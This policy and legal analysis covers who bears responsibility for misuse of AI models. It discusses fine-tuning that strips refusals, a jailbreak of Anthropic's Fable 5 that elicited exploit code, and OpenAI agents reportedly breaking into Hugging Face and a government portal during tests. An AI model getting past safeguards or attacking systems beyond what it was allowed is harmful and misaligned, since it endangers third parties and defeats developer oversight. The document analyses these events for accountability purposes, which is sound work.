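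The benefits of releasing open weights may easily exceed $1.6 million. Researchers can study the model, small companies can build on it, and defenders can run it during an emergency without asking permission. But the people who benefit may not be the people who pay, and this is the core of the moral question. A developer that knowingly moves a cost onto hospitals and water companies owes them something in return, such as early warning or a contribution to patching. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa discuss a rule that would let a party recover the cost of its precautions. The moral case for a similar rule here is strong, though it would be hard to decide which hospitals could claim and how much.

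Whether a release does any harm depends on what is already available. If attackers can download an equally capable model from somebody else, the total stays at $7 million after the release, and the developer has transferred nothing. The developer who first openly releases a dangerous capability bears the most responsibility. That developer also has options besides fully open or closed release. Boulanin and colleagues, writing about academics, reject a simple choice between the two and suggest releasing a version with reduced capabilities or leaving out problematic details. An AI company could do the same with a model that is dangerous in only one field.

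Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can make another party responsible. Suppose someone trains an open model to stop refusing and posts the result, and a stranger uses it to attack a hospital. The attacker is no less guilty because someone else removed the refusals. The person who removed them created a foreseeable danger, so most of the argument for holding developers responsible applies to them too, especially if they advertised the model as suitable for hacking. The original developer could also have foreseen the change, because anyone who publishes weights knows that others can retrain them. But its responsibility lies in the decision to release the weights, and it would make no sense to blame it for failing to monitor a copy on a stranger's computer.

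The argument for holding deployers responsible applies to nobody if the attacker runs the model at home. A website that hosts the altered model can still take it down, but its operators know little about who downloaded it. That leaves more of the work to the state and other defenders.

### A product that joins several models

Many products combine several models, which may come from different companies. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes research systems that divide a task among components for planning, searching the literature, writing code and criticising the results. One of them, Coscientist, combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to carry out chemistry tasks.

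A company could build a network-testing product in the same way. One model reads a program and describes a flaw, a second writes code from the description, and a third selects which machines to run the code on. Each developer might test its own model and find nothing alarming, because no single model can attack a hospital. Somebody might still use the combined product to attack one.

The company that joined the models had both the opportunity and the reason to test them together, so this is not the responsibility void it first appears to be. The company created the combined capability and should answer for it as a developer would, even if it never trained a model. The component models' developers are responsible for describing their models accurately and fixing faults that the company reports. If the second model's safeguards failed, its developer also contributed to the harm, but in a different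 way from the company. In Braham and van Hees's terms, the responsibility is fragmented.

Assigning responsibility for an attack that involved several components requires a record of what each one did. King calls for complete provenance in automated science, meaning a traceable history of each result. Investigators need the same kind of record after an attack. A company that keeps no such record should not benefit from the resulting confusion, since it could have kept one.

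### A small firm without experts

A company of five people can now easily join models together, which raises the question of how much such a small company can be expected to do about misuse. In roundtables and interviews for SIPRI's report, which covers smaller firms as well as large developers, many representatives of small and medium-sized enterprises said that they seldom prioritised dual-use risks and that the largest companies were much better prepared to handle them. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry. Boulanin and colleagues find that these firms typically have few or no resources for spotting misuse, and often lack the vocabulary to connect their work with peace and security.

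The evidence comes from discussions rather than a survey, and Boulanin and colleagues call part of it anecdotal. It does not measure what proportion of small firms lack safeguards or how often people misuse their products. The finding is still plausible, because a firm of five people is unlikely to employ a biosecurity specialist.

Lack of expertise excuses a firm from some duties. A small firm cannot repeat a large developer's tests, for example, so it is unreasonable to blame it for not doing so. But the firm still chose to sell the product. If it cannot check who is using a network-testing tool, it can remove the dangerous functions, pay another company to do the checks, or not offer the tool. Similarly, a restaurant that cannot afford refrigeration may not serve raw fish, and its size does not excuse it if customers get sick.

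In the cost example, once the developer has acted, the deployer's checks prevent a further $1.6 million of loss. They are worthwhile at $1 million, but not if a small firm would have to spend $3 million on new staff to carry them out. In that case the best option is for the developer to act alone, at a total of $6 million. A ready-made screening service that brought the firm's cost below $1.6 million would make its checks worthwhile again. The developer or the government may therefore have a duty to provide the means to check before anyone can fairly require small firms to do so.

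The firms themselves told SIPRI that they wanted risk-management frameworks suited to their size, in the form of checklists, self-assessments and basic protocols for screening users. Checklists would help with familiar dangers, such as a customer who cannot show that he owns the network he wants to test. They would do little against misuse that their writers had not foreseen, so someone with more expertise would have to keep them up to date.

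### What "shared responsibility" has to specify

Each of the four arguments is partly right, but it is not enough to conclude that everyone shares responsibility. Thompson's account of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates why. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and its report described a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared". Thompson objects that such phrases do not identify who failed to share the information, so readers cannot tell which positions to redesign.

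Developers, deployers and governments can all sign a declaration that they share responsibility for preventing network attacks, and then do nothing. A binding version might require the deployer's head of security to suspend an account within 24 hours of finding that its owner is attacking someone else's network, and to send the record to the developer. The developer's head of safety would then have seven days to find out whether other customers could repeat the attack, and to warn the other deployers.

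This version names an officer, an act, the event that triggers it and a deadline. It also needs to give the officers the means to comply, because a head of security who must ask the sales department before suspending a customer lacks the power to carry out the duty. Someone outside both companies must be able to inspect the records, and a missed deadline must have a consequence even if no hospital is harmed. Otherwise each company will be tempted to rely on the other's precautions, as in the example with the equal split. For the same reason, the agreement should state that one party's failure does not excuse the other's.

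The agreement should also cover cases where a duty becomes impossible to fulfil. For example, if the developer publishes the model's weights, the deployer can no longer suspend everyone who uses the model. Ignoring this would leave a gap when defenders most need help. The agreement could require the developer to notify defenders before the release and help pay for patching.

People given precise duties may do only what the list requires. Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers, named individuals whose job is to watch how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands, but the overseers' responsibilities would be precisely defined. An overseer for AI misuse would have to work across several companies, and no single company can authorise that. The companies could create the post by contract, but only a government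 could extend the overseer's authority to a developer that refused to sign.

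## Legal duties and liability at each stage

The law can bind a developer in two ways, even if the developer has signed no agreement. Before any harm occurs, regulatory duties require a company to take specific steps, such as testing a model or reporting an incident, and officials can penalise a breach even if nobody is hurt. After harm occurs, liability rules determine who must compensate the victim.

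A company's compliance with regulation does not by itself determine whether it owes damages. In the hospital case, the developer of the model behind the chatbot might have met every regulatory duty and still owe damages. It might also have filed a report late and owe the hospital nothing, because the delay did not cause the break-in.

The table gives the main rules in the European Union and in the three American states with safety laws for the most advanced models. EU law calls the developer a "provider", while the state laws use "frontier developer".

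| Stage | Responsible party | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | EU: provider of a model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission; test and secure the model; reduce its risks | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Development | US states: large frontier developer | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeats |
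| Deployment | EU: provider of a general-purpose model | Tell downstream providers what the model can and cannot do | As for development in the EU |
| Deployment | US states: frontier developer | Publish a transparency report by the release date | As for development in the states, for large developers only |
| Deployment | Firm that uses another company's model | Take reasonable care under general law | Damages if carelessness causes harm |
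| Incident | EU: provider of a model with systemic risk | Report serious incidents without undue delay | As for development in the EU |
| Incident | US states: frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days or 72 hours | As for development in the states, for large developers only |
| Harm | Misuser | Obey criminal law | Prison or a fine, and damages |
| Harm | EU: manufacturer of a defective product | Compensate injured people | Damages, without proof of fault |
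| Harm | US: anyone whose negligence caused the harm | Compensate the victim | Damages |

### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception.

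Under Article 55, the provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act does not specify a number of days. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which helps signatories show that they comply with the act, sets a limit of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

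Article 53 requires a provider of any general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy and the technical means of integrating it. Only a separate list of documents for the authorities includes the results of adversarial tests. The small firm in the hospital case could therefore receive everything on the annex's list and still not learn that the model had passed a simulated network attack. The firm could argue that nobody can understand a model's capabilities without that fact, which seems right, but a more specific rule would be better.

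Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence do not have to supply this documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 55 applies to open and closed models alike.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. A recall would work well against a hosted model, which the provider can switch off, but would do little about copies of an open-weight model.

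### When a modifier becomes a provider

Somebody who retrains another company's model may become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the retraining takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. When the original figure is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first.

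For an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold at which a modifier takes on a provider's duties is 10²⁵ operations. Someone who uses 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of that threshold, to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests has no such duties. Yet this change may matter more to a hospital than a large retraining that improves the model's Portuguese. A compute test is worth having because it is easy to apply and spares thousands of harmless modifiers from paperwork, but it does not measure danger. A second test for modifications that remove safeguards would cover the obvious gap.

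American state law also leaves out those who modify someone else's model, but for a different reason. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. A developer must count the compute it spends on fine-tuning as well as on the original training. But on the most natural reading, someone who spends 10²¹ operations on another developer's model has not personally used 10²⁶, and so falls outside the definition.

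### Compensation in Europe

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Victims claiming negligence must therefore rely on national law.

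The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

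Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, even if it contributed to the damage. The preamble mentions attackers who exploit a cybersecurity weakness in a product. In the hospital case, that description fits the maker of the hospital's flawed software better than the developer of the AI model, because the software failed to keep the intruder out, while the model did what the intruder wanted.

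A patient suing the model's developer would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. That claim might succeed if a one-line trick had defeated the safeguards. It would be much weaker if the attacker had needed weeks of skilled work, because nobody can reasonably expect a model to be impossible to jailbreak.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A patient whose condition worsened after a postponed operation could sue, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own costs.

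The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This clearly exempts a hobbyist's model, but courts will probably have to decide whether it also exempts a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. That test does not depend on compute, so a business that removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could be liable without being a provider under the AI Act.

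### Three American states

Congress has passed no comparable law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 in July.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
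|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same | The same |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

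Summaries of the New York act differ because the legislature amended it after passing it. Levi and colleagues describe a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a condition that training cost more than $100 million. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses a threshold of 50 people and has no cost condition. These differences are consistent with a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March and that it aligned key definitions with California's.

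The reporting period also starts at different points in different states. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the developer has 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it cannot wait until its investigation is finished to report.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill also required outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement. In Illinois, the auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, barred the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other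 (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It let the developer pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result.

All three laws are built on the idea of a "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also do so in one of these ways:

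- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The attack on the hospital would fall outside the definition because one hospital's losses are too small and a person directed the attack. Even a gang that used a model to shut down a hundred hospitals might fall outside it if its members supervised each step. A prosecutor could argue that someone who picks a target and leaves the agent to work overnight is not meaningfully supervising it. Still, the definition covers human misuse of models for weapons much more clearly than for hacking, although hacking has the most recorded cases of misuse so far.

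The acts also exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is a legal version of the marginal-risk test. For example, it covers chatbot output that only repeats material from a library book.

A dangerous capability found in testing is not in itself a critical safety incident. Most of the incident categories require a death, an injury or other harm to have already occurred. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. State officials will mainly learn of new capabilities from the risk assessments in transparency reports and from summaries of the risks of internal use, which large developers normally send every three months. If open-weight models catch up in about four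 months, defenders have only about one month left to prepare by the time a finding is three months old.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

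Victims cannot use these acts to sue. The New York and Illinois texts expressly create no private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. All three preserve duties and remedies under other law, so compensation depends on ordinary tort law. Under the New York act, a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm, which in a case of misuse will usually be the criminal.

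### A crime between the fault and the harm

To win a negligence case in the United States, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The defendant may argue that a third party's later choice, called an intervening act, broke the causal link between the carelessness and the harm.

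The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, limits this defence. Under section 449 of its second edition, a third party's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. The pharmacist who left the morphine cabinet open therefore could not use the burglar's guilt as a defence. Section 448 generally excuses a defendant whose carelessness merely gave a criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that somebody might use it to commit such a crime. The third edition reaches similar results with a single test, which is whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless.

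For a hosted model, the argument would run as follows:

1. The developer or deployer could see that a customer was probing a hospital's network, and did not suspend the account.
2. Suspending such accounts is a reasonable precaution because customers sometimes use models for hacking.
3. The customer hacked the hospital.
4. His crime is the hazard that the precaution exists to prevent, so it does not excuse the company.

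The hospital would still have to prove the first two steps. A company that monitored its customers sensibly and missed one clever attacker was not negligent. The hospital must also show that suspension would probably have prevented the harm, which it might not have done if the attacker had other suitable models readily available. Courts in many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a patient with a physical injury would have a stronger claim than a hospital that lost revenue.

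In older cases, the outcome depended heavily on which precaution the defendant had left out. In 2003, a federal judge in New York allowed claims against Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001 to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that Boeing's cockpit doors were too easy to force, and keeping intruders out is one purpose of such a door. Federal appeals courts rejected claims against fertiliser manufacturers after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. In the World Trade Center case, the bombers had made an explosive by combining a product that was safe in itself with other ingredients.

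A hosted model with poor monitoring resembles the cockpit door. An open-weight model is closer to the fertiliser, though the comparison is imperfect because a developer may have measured its model's skill at attacks before release, and no fertiliser manufacturer tested its product that way. Since the developer cannot suspend users after release, the victim would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless. If a court accepted that, section 449 would prevent the developer from using the attacker's crime as a defence.

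The court might well reject it. It would weigh the danger against the benefits of an open model, and consider whether the attacker could have downloaded an equally capable model elsewhere. A developer would be in the weakest position if it released the first openly available model with a dangerous skill, against the advice of its own testers. Someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result to hackers is easier to sue than either kind of developer, provided the victim can find that person and they can pay damages.

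No American court appears to have ruled on whether a third party's crime excuses the developer of a general-purpose model from liability. In the nearest decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let negligence and product-liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot after a teenage user's suicide. No third party committed a crime in that case, and the ruling came before any trial.

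A California lawsuit may clarify what care a developer owes the public. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges public nuisance and unfair competition but has not yet proved these claims. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

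No human told the agents to attack in this case, so OpenAI cannot blame a criminal customer. A ruling for California would not settle whether a developer is liable when a customer does order an attack. But in October, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta claimed that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not "perpetrate or enable" cyberattacks. "Enable" would cover misuse by customers. Taken literally, it would also make developers liable for attacks that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, which goes further than negligence law does.

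California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up its profits from the risky ones. It also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Bonta as counting 80 known incidents. If each were a single violation, the penalty would be $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but an order to change its practices would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalty.

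### Voluntary commitments

AI companies have made several promises that go beyond these laws, but they can usually withdraw them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The accord leaves room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A signatory that skipped its external audit would break a promise to the President but would not owe anyone a fine or damages for that reason alone.

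Anthropic had earlier promised more than the accord does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' capabilities, contained a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge that lapses when competition is close gives no protection when a company is most tempted to cut corners, even though Anthropic can make a serious argument that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful developers.

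A large developer in California must follow the safety framework it publishes or face a penalty. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully remove a pause pledge from its framework, but it could not leave the pledge on its website and ignore it. Enforcing these frameworks may encourage developers to promise less in the first place, so the law needs to set some minimum requirements for what they contain.

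A misleading promise can also create liability. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If the state wins on this point, a developer that advertises strict controls will have to maintain them or stop advertising them.

### Should a report or an audit protect a developer from lawsuits?

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to accept outside checks. A developer could have defended itself against some lawsuits by showing that a state-approved organisation had certified its model. The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk, but developers do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit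 carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The act creates no liability merely for failing to meet such a standard.

This is close to the ordinary rule of negligence law, where complying with a safety statute is evidence of care but doesn't prove it. A jury can still find a developer careless after hearing that it passed its audit. The designation process should still help, because a judge will find it easier to assess an audit from a body whose methods and conflicts of interest the state has examined. The office of Senator McNerney, the act's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

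The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, is a bill that would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. A victim could not win against such a developer by proving only ordinary negligence, however serious the harm.

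There are good arguments for giving developers some protection from lawsuits. Fear of being sued discourages audits as well as record-keeping, because an auditor who finds a problem may create evidence for the next plaintiff. Clear protection could lead more developers to agree to voluntary audits, and the public would learn of more dangers before they caused harm. It might also help a small company that could not survive one large claim, even a weak one.

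The case against giving audited developers complete protection from lawsuits is mainly about incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm to others. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard. But if a $500,000 audit gives complete protection without examining that safeguard, the developer's cheapest choice is to buy the audit and leave the $5 million of harm to the victims. A better audit would reduce the problem, but the science of testing models changes quickly, and auditors depend on developers for their fees. Complete protection would also remove lawsuits, the one form of enforcement that does not depend on an official's willingness to act.

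Legal protection for reporting is easier to justify than legal protection for passing an audit. Under NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the developer that sent it, but still let them prove the same facts from the developer's records. American evidence law already treats repairs similarly. A plaintiff generally cannot prove that a company was negligent by showing that it fixed a danger after an accident.

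SB 813 treats audits about right, since it rewards a good audit without making it decisive in court. It does not protect reports from being used in lawsuits, and a developer in California must still report a critical safety incident even if the report might help a plaintiff. Such protection would matter most for findings that no law requires anyone to report, which include most of the dangerous capabilities found in testing.

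### Bills since the November 2026 elections

Several federal proposals would change this position. Before the elections, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

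The Democrats then won both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the party plans bills on independent testing and company liability for the new Congress. Bills not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The most detailed change since the vote concerns the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced models. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. On 19 November Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US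 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Illinois could have lost its audits under the original bill, but would presumably keep them under the revised version if the federal rule was weaker.

Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Covered companies would have to be able to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, so they may not have intended to exclude it.

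Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would gain from one set of rules instead of several, which is a reason to compare the draft closely with the state laws it would override.

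The president could also veto any strong bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stricter AI rules, points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might attract that much support, but he does not include liability in that list.

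## Three disputes over responsibility in 2026

Courts have decided very little about who is responsible for dangerous AI capabilities, so in 2026 companies and officials had to work out responsibility during each incident. The table covers three cases from that summer. The US government acted against two Anthropic models, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website.

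| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Amazon researchers | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Who controlled the system | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI (the agent), Services Australia (the portal) |
| Who suffered | Customers who lost access | Hugging Face | Services Australia and the portal's users |
| Who learned of it, and when | US officials on 11 June, Anthropic by 12 June | The public on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Services Australia on 10 September |
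| Who chose the remedy | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | OpenAI; California has asked a court to order more | Services Australia |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the government did not object.

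Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them, and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if the models failed.

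Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. By about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline for everyone.

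The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This is credible, since few online services could introduce nationality checks in an evening. Anthropic made the final choice to shut down worldwide, but Commerce bears much of the responsibility because its order left the company no other way to comply.

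### How serious was the finding?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort.

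Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the flaws as minor and already known, and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

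The two sides disagreed partly because officials asked whether the safeguards had failed, while Anthropic asked whether the failure gave an attacker anything new. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this finding added almost no risk. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought the response was out of proportion to the research. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report, so neither the comparison nor her opinion is fully independent.

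The comparison also doesn't address officials' worry that a safeguard that fails on a harmless request might fail on a harmful one too. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would reach only material inside this safety margin. At the end of June, it reported that nobody had found a technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the finding was, though the government may have had unpublished evidence.

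Anthropic was less convincing about its first response. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks legitimate coding requests more often.

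There was no agreed scale for judging such a finding, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others can obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic based its defence in June on that same point, so someone other than the affected developer should do the scoring.

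### How the models came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

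Mythos 5's partners lost at least 14 days. If open-weight models catch up at writing exploits in about four months, those days were roughly 12% of the defenders' head start. The real loss was probably smaller, because the order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the shutdown, states that its testing scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Another company seems to have drawn the same conclusion. On 26 June it limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce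 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Is hosted access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau, BIS, tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to a model as an export.

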